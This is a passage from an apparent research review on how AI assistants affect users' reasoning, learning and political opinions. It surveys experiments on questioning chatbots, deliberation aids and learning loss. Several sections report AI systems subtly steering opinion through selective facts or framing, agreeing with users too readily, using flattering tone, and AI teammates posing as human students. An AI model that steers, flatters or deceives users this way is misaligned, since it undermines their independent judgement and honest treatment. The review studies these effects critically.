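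MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people who got questions were better at recognising flawed logic than either of the other groups. The questions also made people want more information before making up their minds. This is encouraging for reasoning because the explanations helped less, even though they came from a system that never made a mistake. However, people who became suspicious of every statement would also catch more of the flawed ones, so it matters whether participants still accepted the valid ones.

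The question about the aggressive player is leading, because the obvious answer is no. That answer is correct, since one case can't establish a general rule. But if the AI had misclassified a sound argument, the same technique could have led people to reject it.

People can also recognise a bad argument without changing sides. Someone can reject the story about the stabbing and still believe, on better evidence, that violent games cause aggression. But an assistant could steer users by choosing which bad arguments to question. If it challenged the stabbing story but not "I've played for years and never hurt anyone", its questions would be logically correct but would still make the critics of video games look worse.

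Spotting a flaw is different from connecting perspectives, so the experiment is weak evidence about integration. A Socratic writing tool might require more integration, because its users have to develop their own argument. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a pilot in which four people wrote a short essay and discussed its weaknesses with a chatbot that asked them questions. One participant said it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me", while another complained that it asked something the essay's next sentences already answered. The pilot was too small to show whether the essays improved.

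### A neutral questioner before a group discussion

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a much larger test in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in groups of three. Each group discussed police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

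Before the discussion, everyone read a neutral summary of the policy and spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to an "AI Reflector", which had instructions to stay strictly neutral. It helped people state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and explore how an opponent might reason. Others answered written questions on the same points, without AI. The rest watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy by text with no AI present.

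The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which covers seven aspects of a debate, including how well people justify their claims, whether they respect counterarguments and whether they look for agreement. Groups that had used the AI scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or answered the written questions (d = 0.27). The written questions alone made no detectable difference. So the benefit seems to come from the conversation, in which the AI can ask about a vague answer, rather than from the questions themselves. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed.

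High scores on this index overlap with integrative complexity. One participant wrote about the cameras, "These advantages do exist, but live public scanning is too wide a dragnet", then argued that searches backed by warrants could do the same job. The writer accepts that the other side has a point, so the message could score at least a 3 for integrative complexity. But groups can also raise their scores on the index by giving more reasons for one side. When Li and colleagues examined the seven aspects separately, the only significant gain they report for the AI in the full sample was in justifying claims, and only compared with the written questions.

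Another weakness in the scoring is that the same language model, Gemma, acted as the reflector and judged the discussions. It might have given higher scores to participants who had picked up its phrasing. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, and they report high consistency.

The results for stances, on a seven-point scale, are more complicated:

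| | AI Reflector | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average movement by the end of the discussion | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

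People changed sides about twice as often after a seven-minute conversation with an AI as after a video, even though the AI was instructed not to press anyone to change their mind. By the end of the discussion that followed, the groups had moved by similar amounts. Li and colleagues conclude that the AI brought forward changes that discussion would have caused anyway, and that it doesn't systematically steer people.

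The equal totals are weak evidence for the second conclusion because they count movement in either direction. If the AI had moved people only toward one side while the video group moved both ways, the averages could have been the same. Li and colleagues also report that the direction of change over the whole experiment didn't differ between the conditions, which is more relevant. But finding no difference doesn't show that the conditions were equivalent, and by then everyone had also had a discussion with two other people. The direction of movement immediately after the AI conversation would be a better measure of steering, especially because most people who use an assistant won't go straight into a structured debate.

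Participants in all three conditions, including the control group, moved about a third of a point toward opposing both facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements. If the researchers had tested only the AI, this shift could easily have looked like the result of a liberal slant in its questions.

People who answered the written questions alone had more extreme stances afterwards than people who watched the video (d = 0.14), even though they felt they understood the policy less well. The AI seems to have helped people think about their opponents. Before the discussion, its users reported more empathy with the other side (d = 0.15) and a better understanding of the other side's reasons (d = 0.17) than those who wrote alone. After the discussion, only the difference in empathy remained significant. During the discussion, the distance between each group's most extreme members narrowed most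 in the groups that had talked to the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in the video groups.

### Mentioning people on both sides

A chatbot can also broaden a conversation by telling users that people disagree and letting them ask why. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) tested this with 300 people in Japan, who used chatbots based on GPT-3.5 to form opinions on topics from school debating competitions, such as whether restaurants should offer doggy bags.

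A plain chatbot only answered questions. An "expositive" one added short summaries of what a supporter and an opponent might think. A "suggestive" one mentioned that one kind of person would be in favour and another against, but gave their reasons only if the user asked. A fourth version added links to the suggestive one that users could click to ask about those people's opinions.

Users of the suggestive chatbot asked more questions and spent longer on the task than users of the plain and expositive ones. They also tended to write longer opinions from more varied perspectives than users of the plain chatbot. The expositive chatbot summarized both sides, but its users put in about as much effort as the plain chatbot's. Apparently, giving people both views at once can satisfy their curiosity before they have done any thinking.

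Drawing on several perspectives is close to differentiation, but users could have copied those perspectives from the chatbot's replies, and listing them isn't integration. The extra time could also explain some of the difference, since users might have written more varied opinions if they had spent as long with the plain chatbot.

These findings cover effort and breadth, not which side users took. The chatbot's choice of people to mention could still steer users. On doggy bags, it might say that some environmentalists would be in favour and some restaurant owners against. If it mentioned food safety inspectors instead of restaurant owners, opposition would sound less self-interested, even though both versions name one group on each side. The chatbot's standard sentence also put supporters first. A developer could easily randomise the order, but choosing equally credible people requires a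 judgement about the issue.

### Rewording messages between opponents

An assistant can also help two people talk to each other without joining the argument. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave political opponents a language model that suggested how to rephrase their messages during an online conversation so that the other person would feel understood.

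The assistant's rewordings improved the tone of the conversations and participants' ratings of them, and reduced political divisiveness. According to The Decoder's *Chatbots can improve online political debate*, Chris Rytting, one of the researchers, described the effects as "leaving policy views unchanged". The assistant also didn't systematically change the content of the conversations. This makes sense because it was rewording what people already wanted to say, so it had less opportunity to introduce arguments for one side than a chatbot that writes its own messages.

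The same feature limits how much it can improve reasoning. People who exchange the same arguments in kinder words haven't necessarily considered anything new, but the wording could still raise their scores. A supporter of the congestion charge might write, "Drivers should stop complaining", and accept the suggestion "I can see why the cost worries you, but I still support the charge." The first message would score a 1, while the second might score a 2 or 3 because it treats the cost as a legitimate concern. The assistant would be responsible for the increase unless the user went on to make such acknowledgements without help.

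People who feel understood may become more willing to listen, so better conversations could improve their reasoning over time. To test this, researchers could have both participants write alone about the issue some weeks later. The Decoder mentions that the researchers found no anomalies in a follow-up survey nearly three months after the experiment, but that doesn't show whether anyone had learned to explain the other side's case.

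### AI teammates in a moral discussion

One experiment scored users' justifications with a measure based on integrative complexity. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) asked 217 university students how a self-driving car should behave when it can save either its passenger or ten pedestrians. The options were to swerve and sacrifice the passenger, stay on course and protect the passenger, or choose at random, treating all lives equally.

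Students first chose an option and explained their reasons alone. They then had a ten-minute text discussion in a group of three, and afterwards chose and explained again alone. The researchers randomly assigned the groups to three conditions:

- 31 groups had three students.
- 29 groups had two students and a supportive AI, which was friendly and encouraged agreement.
- 33 groups had two students and a contrarian AI, which questioned ideas and introduced alternatives.

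Both AIs used GPT-5 and posed as students. Only 23.7% of participants recognised the contrarian AI and 28.8% the supportive one, so the results may not apply to an assistant that people know is an AI. Students in the AI conditions also had one human partner instead of two, so the AI was not the only difference between the groups.

Jin and colleagues measured the complexity of each justification by multiplying two numbers. The first measures differentiation as the variety of moral concerns in the text, using five categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. If *p* is the share of a text's moral language in each category, the variety is the Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*. A text that uses one category gets 0, one that uses two equally gets 0.69, and one that uses all five equally gets 1.61. The second number is the average distance in meaning between the categories, which is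 supposed to represent integration. Because the two numbers are multiplied, a text can't get a high score from one alone.

The logic matches the rule that integration requires differentiation, but distance in meaning is a strange measure of integration. It reflects how different two ideas are, whereas integration depends on whether the writer connects them. Consider two invented justifications:

> The car should swerve, because ten deaths are worse than one. But if people expect their own car to sacrifice them, fewer will buy one, and more people will die in ordinary crashes. So the rule saves lives only if enough passengers accept the risk.

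> The car should swerve. It is safer, it is fair, it is loyal to the community, it respects the law and it is the decent thing to do.

The first explains how two considerations interact, so a trained coder could give it a 5. But its entropy would be low because nearly all of its moral language is about harm. The second lists five values without connecting any of them, and its entropy would be close to the maximum. The central conflict in this dilemma is between the passenger's safety and the pedestrians', both of which fall under care, so the index may miss the trade-off that students had to think about.

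To check the index, two trained raters scored 88 justifications from before and after the discussion. They rated differentiation and integration separately on five-point scales, with substantial agreement (weighted kappas of 0.77 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their combined ratings correlated with the index at 0.68, which is higher than is usual for AutoIC on single paragraphs. But the raters used their own short rubric instead of the standard 1 to 7 scale, and the correlation could come mainly from differentiation.

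Neither AI significantly increased the complexity of students' later justifications compared with the all-student groups. The estimates were positive, at 0.19 for the contrarian AI (p = .118) and 0.11 for the supportive AI (p = .405). The printed standard errors imply more variation than the index's 0 to 1 scale allows, so these estimates can't be points on that scale. Judging by those errors, the contrarian AI's estimated effect is about 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 0.6, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

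The index also seems to have been unreliable in this setting. Students' complexity scores before the discussion barely predicted their scores afterwards, although they wrote about the same dilemma only minutes later. One reason may be that the justifications could be as short as 30 characters, so a single word could change the mix of moral concerns. This much noise would make a real improvement hard to detect.

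The analysis may also have removed part of the supportive AI's effect, because it controlled for the quality of each student's arguments during the discussion, which the supportive AI had improved. In the supportive AI's groups, an average of 86% of students' claims came with a reason or a qualification, compared with 76% in the all-student groups and 77% in the contrarian AI's groups. If better arguments during the discussion led to more complex justifications afterwards, the estimate for the supportive AI excludes that contribution.

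Jin and colleagues describe the supportive AI's result as better integrative reasoning, but a supported claim such as "Swerve, because ten lives are more than one" doesn't integrate anything. They also interpret the AI groups' staying closer to their original moral themes as better focus. It could equally mean the groups explored fewer ideas, perhaps because they had fewer human members.

About one in five students changed their choice after the discussion. The predicted rates were 30% with the contrarian AI, 21% with the supportive AI and 17% in the all-student groups. These differences weren't statistically significant, and Jin and colleagues conclude that students' initial choices mattered more than the AI. But the 95% interval for the contrarian AI runs from 15% to 51%, so students who talked with it could have switched much more often than those in all-student groups, or slightly less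 often.

Jin and colleagues also combined all changes into a single category because some were too rare to analyse separately; only one student went from protecting the passenger to choosing at random. The combined figure shows how often students changed their choice but not which option they moved toward. If one AI had shifted students toward sacrificing the passenger and the other had shifted an equal number toward protecting the passenger, this analysis would have shown no difference between the two AIs.

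## Whether users gain the skill or borrow the assistant's

The students in Jin and colleagues' experiment explained their final choice alone, after their work with the AI teammate had ended. Without that step, a higher score would have been little evidence of learning, because a text written with an assistant can become more complex even if the writer has learned nothing.

### A borrowed paragraph

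Suppose a resident drafts this letter:

> The city should bring in the congestion charge. The centre is choked with cars, and the drivers only think about themselves.

This scores a 1. She asks an assistant to make the letter more balanced and pastes in its reply:

> On the other hand, small shops in the centre rely on customers who drive, and their owners' worry is reasonable. Quieter streets would also bring in people on foot, so the shops with few customers living nearby will lose most.

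The letter could now score a 5, because it takes the shopkeepers seriously and explains when the charge would hurt them. A month later, she writes about fireworks without the assistant:

> The city should ban fireworks. They terrify every dog in the street, and the people who let them off couldn't care less.

She is back to a 1. Now suppose her neighbour also wrote a letter about the charge that scored a 5, but did so by answering an assistant's questions about who would lose from it. His letter about fireworks might read:

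> The city should ban fireworks in gardens. They are the only celebration some families can afford, so the ban is fair only if the city puts on free displays within walking distance.

The two letters about the charge have the same score, so a coder could tell only from the letters about fireworks that he had learned something and she hadn't.

Text written with AI help can also misrepresent what the writer thinks. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people who wrote without one. The paper concludes that such essays fail to convey their writers' actual opinions. Researchers who used these essays to measure opinions could mistake neutrality introduced by the model for moderate views held by the writers.

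### Tests that tell the two apart

The simplest test is to have users write another text without the assistant. Their scores will often drop, but that doesn't show that the assistant did any harm. As Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, people who do worse without a useful tool may do so only because they no longer have it. The useful comparison is again with people who spent the same time on the issue without the assistant.

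Even without the assistant, the resident could score a 5 on the congestion charge by remembering the paragraph about the shops. Testing the resident on a new topic, such as fireworks, rules this out because that paragraph would not help. Participants showed no significant gain on the written dilemmas in Being Muslim Being British, which were a test of this kind. Because scores vary between topics, researchers should randomise which topic comes first.

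Testing users after a delay shows whether the improvement lasts, since someone who has just spent half an hour on trade-offs may look for them in whatever comes next. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people learn to check claims with AI, sets a demanding test of whether people can judge new claims on topics they haven't practised, months later and without help.

Researchers can also check a user's text for overlap with the assistant's messages. Counting shared phrases can detect pasting but not paraphrase, so someone has to compare the arguments as well. The user might have thought of a shared argument without the assistant. If people who never saw the assistant's reply make the same argument just as often, there is little reason to think that users borrowed it.

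### Starting alone or starting with a chatbot

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when people could use a chatbot and how long they had for the task. The 393 participants played city council members. A company that had contaminated the city's water offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits, and participants wrote an essay on whether to accept. They worked from seven documents, including a map of the contamination, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder.

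Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to have a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. Myside bias was again the difference between the number of arguments for each side. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

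| | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Valid arguments, 30 minutes | 4.56 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
| Myside bias, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Documents recalled, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes, but people who began alone did best when given 30. The standard errors imply that essay scores had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Using that estimate, people with early access outscored those with late access by d = 0.66 and those with no access by d = 0.36 when they had 10 minutes. With 30 minutes, people without the chatbot outscored those who had it early by about d = 0.43 and those who had it throughout by about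 d = 0.36.

The reversal is statistically solid, since the effect of timing depended on how long people had (p < .001). The individual comparisons are weaker. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. Pooling the two groups that began alone and comparing them with the two that began with the chatbot gives a gap of about 1.2 points (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 2.0), but this is only a rough guide because the planned tests compared the groups in pairs. With 10 minutes, early and continuous access were significantly better than late access, but not significantly better than no access.

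People who began with the chatbot gained little from the extra time. Compared with the 10-minute groups, those who had 30 minutes and began alone wrote about two more arguments that hadn't appeared in any chatbot reply they had received. The increase was 0.28 for people who had the chatbot early and 0.07 for those who had it throughout. The early group gained little even though its members worked alone for the last 20 minutes, as long as the late group worked alone at the start. Most people who started with the chatbot had it summarise or clarify the documents rather than make the decision, and Zhi and colleagues suspect that this was enough to anchor their later thinking.

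When given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also recalled about one fewer document than people who never had it (d = 0.60). The gap for early access was similar (d = 0.48) but only marginally significant.

### What late access did to myside bias

Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late showed less myside bias than those who never had it (d = 0.53), although both groups wrote about the same number of arguments. Continuous access reduced the myside bias score by a similar amount, but perhaps only because people with continuous access wrote fewer arguments.

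If every argument counted either for or against the offer, the averages imply that essays written without a chatbot contained about 0.4 arguments for the less favoured side, compared with about 0.9 in essays written with late access. Extra time alone did almost nothing for balance. Without a chatbot, people who had 30 minutes made about two more arguments for the side they favoured than people who had 10, but only 0.1 more for the other side.

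The chatbot introduced late broadened the essays, but its users may have borrowed the extra breadth. Eight participants had argued only against the offer before the chatbot appeared. They then added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour, all of which were also in its replies. One of them had read that accepting "offers a clear end to ongoing obligations, possibly saving costs", and wrote in the final essay that it will "offer a clear end to ongoing litigations and saving costs". This closely resembles the resident's pasted paragraph. The participant may have understood the point and been glad of it, but the essay can't show whether they would look for the other side's case next time.

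Zhi and colleagues also checked for overlap in wording. Only 12% to 15% of the participants who had 30 minutes and a chatbot pasted anything from it, but 75% to 94% wrote essays that shared some wording with its replies. This overlap is hard to interpret because people writing about the same seven documents would share many words anyway. Comparing each essay with replies that a different participant received would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

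The experiment tested people's memory without the chatbot, but it didn't include a second essay, a new topic or a delayed test. A list of arguments also scores as well as an explanation of how they fit together, so the results are better evidence about differentiation than about integration.

### Rich conversations, ordinary essays

A lively conversation may not mean that a user is learning. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) had 20 students learn about the internet and the power grid, one with ChatGPT and the other with Google, for ten minutes each. After each session, the students wrote an essay without the tool but could consult their notes.

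The students wrote longer and more varied queries to ChatGPT, averaging 10.5 words against 5.3 for Google. But two science teachers who graded the essays on seven qualities found a clear difference only in accuracy, where ChatGPT users scored 4.08 out of 5 and Google users 3.60. Overall scores were about the same, though a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate difference. An elaborate query can still leave the work of connecting ideas to ChatGPT, as when one student asked it to put everything it had said into "one flowing, cohesive essay".

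In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations between a chatbot and 152 people in the United States and India about issues such as crime and unemployment. The chatbot was instructed to guide people through the evidence without giving answers. When explanation made up more of its replies, people tended to gain more political knowledge, but only to the extent that their own messages showed signs of thinking, such as words for causes, insight or doubt. Their confidence also rose with more explanation, even apart from any insight they expressed. An assistant that explains an issue well may therefore make passive users feel better informed without teaching them much.

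These are correlations, and people who already reason carefully may both write that way and learn more. The chatbot also had the survey questions in advance, and participants answered the same questions again right after the conversation. The result therefore does not show that anyone could reason better about another issue.

### After the assistant has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that assistance can weaken later performance. In three experiments with 1,222 people, some participants worked through practice problems with GPT-5 and then lost access to it without warning. On the next three problems, they did worse than people who had never had it, by d = 0.45 and 0.20 in the two experiments on fractions and d = 0.42 in the one on reading comprehension. The comparison group had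 no AI either, so the lack of a tool can't explain the difference. The 0.45 may be too high, because the first experiment dropped more weak participants from the comparison group than from the AI group.

In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, which was no better than the 77% solved by the comparison group, who had practised alone. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may have contributed to these results.

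Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, whereas Contractor and Reyes (2026) waited a week and found a more encouraging result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, they gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. They allowed AI in half the laboratories and banned it in the other half. A week later, everyone took a test and wrote a new essay on the same topic without help.

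Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight after the session and 0.21 higher a week later. Their unaided essays were 0.24 standard deviations better. The gains on the later test and the unaided essays fell just short of significance (p = .068 and .083). Contractor and Reyes also used a detector, which flagged far more AI-generated text in these students' first essays than in the other group's. That difference had almost disappeared by the second essay, so the later gain was in the students' own writing.

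Graders rated the first essays of students who had AI do the writing for them 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, their unaided essays were rated 0.14 standard deviations below the other group's. These students were only 9% of the AI users and chose their own approach, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they clearly illustrate a borrowed skill. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered learners toward using the same AI tool for help instead of finished answers. This improved later test scores in four of them.

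Neither experiment involved a contested issue. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average with the chatbot's help, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

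The study had no comparison group, so boredom or harder items could explain the decline. The more secure finding is that participants showed no significant improvement in judging items before each conversation, even after weeks of practice. The chatbot was built to correct beliefs, and it seems to have done that without teaching people how to check new stories.

None of these experiments scored integrative complexity, so how far their results apply to it is a matter of judgement. I expect the difference between getting help and getting answers to carry over, because a user gets no practice in finding trade-offs when the assistant writes them for her.

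### Asking people whether they improved

Users' own reports are a poor measure of whether they have learned anything. Zhi and colleagues' participants rated their own critical thinking almost identically in every group, although the groups differed in their essays and memory. Contractor and Reyes found that AI raised test scores without changing how much students thought they knew. Students who hadn't had AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which a language model improved people's logical reasoning but left them poor at judging their own performance.

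Self-reports can therefore miss a real change or show one that didn't happen, which is a reason for caution about the empathy and humility ratings in the experiments with arguing chatbots. People are the best source on whether they felt they understood the other side, but researchers need to ask them to explain its case to find out whether they actually understood it.

### If the assistant is always there

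The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is our basic nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include things outside the brain. His view suggests an objection to all these tests. We don't judge an accountant by what she can do without a spreadsheet. Similarly, if the resident will have an assistant whenever she writes to the council, it may not matter what she could write without one.

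This is a good argument as far as the letter is concerned. The council benefits from a fair account of the shopkeepers' position, whoever thought of it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, notes that people who hand over memory and calculation to tools have often specialised in other mental work instead of becoming less capable.

But permanent access doesn't guarantee better work. Zhi and colleagues' continuous group had the chatbot for the whole task, and when given 30 minutes, they wrote essays that were, if anything, worse than those written without one. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o. But if it could write an essay that scored 7 for everybody, the aided score would measure only the model's skill.

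People also have to think to ask the assistant. The resident forms many of her opinions while talking with neighbours or reading the news, without an assistant open. Even with one on her phone, she has no reason to ask for arguments against the charge if she believes there are none.

When people do ask, they need some skill of their own to judge the answer. In the classic example of an extended mind, a man with a poor memory trusts his notebook automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that generative AI doesn't fit this model because users have to decide when to trust it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals analysing data with an AI agent. Their expertise had more effect on whether the result was valid and they could defend it than on whether it looked finished. Novices tended to paste and accept the agent's output, while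 experts questioned it.

On a contested issue, this skill also protects users against steering. If an assistant leaves out the night cleaner, a user will notice only if she can think of the cleaner herself. A user who borrows the assistant's reasoning can also pick up its bias. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe medical trainees who learned with a biased AI system and later repeated its systematic error in decisions they made alone, although they did slightly better on cases the system had got right.

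An experiment can include both measures by having each person write one letter with the assistant and another without it. But researchers can't use the aided letter to predict how well someone will write the unaided one. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) tried this kind of prediction with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, and the predictions from people's aided performance overestimated how well they later did alone.

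## How conclusions move when the assistant is not told to persuade

When a resident asks an ordinary assistant about the congestion charge, it probably hasn't been set up as a debater or a Socratic tutor, and nobody has told it to change her mind. Its answers may still influence her conclusions, because they include some facts and leave out others, and because the assistant may agree with her too readily. Anyone who builds an assistant to raise integrative complexity (IC) will probably start from a model that already has this influence.

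### Ordinary discussion and Deliberative Polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the influence of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models were close to their default state, and their only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policy proposals, had them chat with a model for about ten minutes, then asked again. The 65 proposals covered taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of AI chatbots. The researchers encouraged participants to explore their own views and use the chatbot as a discussion partner. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead.

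About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved an average of 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 points on chatbot policy, counting movement in either direction.

These raw changes overstate the models' influence. People who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers, and an average that ignores direction adds these differences up instead of letting them cancel. The travel group shows how much opinions move without any discussion of the issue. Opinions moved significantly more in the policy group, so the conversations had an effect, but it was smaller than 0.94 or 1.30 points. It may have been much smaller, since in Li and colleagues' experiment on group deliberation, people who only watched an unrelated video moved more than half as far as those who talked to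 the AI.

To judge whether the movement was desirable, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with the results of Deliberative Polls, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. Four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 had already covered the same 65 proposals.

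The argument for this standard is that people who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree on a fair way to think about one. Participants in these polls learn a measurable amount about the issues and hear from people who disagree with them. If they change their minds, it is mainly for reasons they recognise as good. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that if an assistant moves opinion in the same directions as the polls, there is preliminary reason to think it is informing its users.

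The models passed this test. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, both for the political issues (p = .02) and for chatbot policy (p = .01). The travel group showed no sign of this relationship, so it came from discussing the issues.

However, correlation is a weak test for steering because it ignores constant gaps. A model could push support for every proposal up by an extra half point, and the results could still correlate perfectly with the polls. Many of the energy proposals call for a faster move away from fossil fuels, so this extra push would favour one side of politics. Researchers need to compare the sizes of the shifts as well as their pattern.

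The polls may also be slanted. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose what goes into the briefing materials. If the briefing writers and the models rely on similar sources, they could share a bias that the comparison wouldn't reveal.

Hewitt and colleagues list several other limits. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. The ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. An assistant might also give people better information than a poll does, in which case it would score worse on the benchmark. The researchers therefore advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

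Opinions also did not converge after the AI conversations as they had in the original polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after the conversations. The overall spread of opinions (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations. That rise was not significantly greater than the travel group's (p = .07), so the models may not have pushed people apart, but there is no sign that they brought them together.

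Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed with users too much, though they did not test this. Another difference is that participants in a Deliberative Poll meet people who disagree with them. If a chatbot misdescribes a night cleaner's objections to a congestion charge, she isn't there to correct it.

The six models had similar effects on users' opinions, although users rated them quite differently. Users found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. A user's impression of an assistant is therefore a poor guide to how much it has changed their opinion. Hewitt and colleagues did not measure whether anyone reasoned better after the conversation.

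### Do complex answers persuade?

An assistant might change users' conclusions just by demonstrating complex reasoning. *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that could fit this. The researchers asked 937 American adults to gather information from ChatGPT for an imagined social situation, such as a discussion among neighbours about rebuilding a highway. Each person had one of six topics, half of them controversial. In the 747 conversations the researchers could analyse, people who received more complex answers liked them less, but their attitudes on the issue became more positive.

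This is a correlation, because Xue and colleagues randomly assigned the topics but not the complexity of the answers. ChatGPT wrote more complex answers on controversial topics, and users' questions may also have affected the complexity. Someone who already knew a lot about immigration might have asked harder questions, received more complex answers and been readier to change her attitude for reasons unrelated to that complexity. The researchers also scored each conversation as a whole, so the change in attitude might have come first. A user who was already warming to an idea could have asked follow-up questions that drew out more complex answers.

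The study measured complexity with an index of small grammatical words, not with IC. The index rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, conjunctions and negations, so adding "but" to introduce the other side's concern lowers the score. LIWC's "analytic thinking" score uses the same index and matches expert coding of IC poorly. High scores probably reflect formal prose more than connections between perspectives.

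The question still deserves a proper experiment, because if complexity itself persuades, an assistant that demonstrates good reasoning also makes whichever side its answer favours more persuasive. Even a slight lean would then sway users more in a sophisticated answer than in a crude one.

Researchers could test this with four versions of an assistant, which would argue for or against the congestion charge in a simple or complex way. If both complex versions moved people further toward the side they argued for than the simple versions did, complexity would strengthen whatever lean the assistant had. If both complex versions moved people toward the charge, even the one arguing against it, complex discussion would favour the charge for some other reason, perhaps by revealing benefits people had overlooked.

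### Choosing among true facts

An assistant can also influence users through an ordinary factual summary. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events: the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which was told to write as a historian and teacher or to take a liberal or conservative perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

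| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | d = 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal perspective | 3.67 | d = 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative perspective | 3.36 | d = −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a slant. But the result is fragile, because the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when Shu and colleagues looked at each group separately. The comparison also can't show whether GPT-4o leaned to the left of a fair account or Wikipedia leaned to the right of one.

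Movement toward the middle would again be a poor sign of neutrality. The average reader of Wikipedia was already on the liberal side of the midpoint, so the deliberately conservative summaries brought the average closer to the middle. But they significantly moved only conservative readers.

In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), participants used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers varied whether the information favoured or opposed the system and whether the tool's tone was neutral or highly flattering. The choice of information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both had less effect on people who already knew something about ranked-choice voting, which supports the idea that users need prior knowledge to resist a slant.

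### Suggestions while writing

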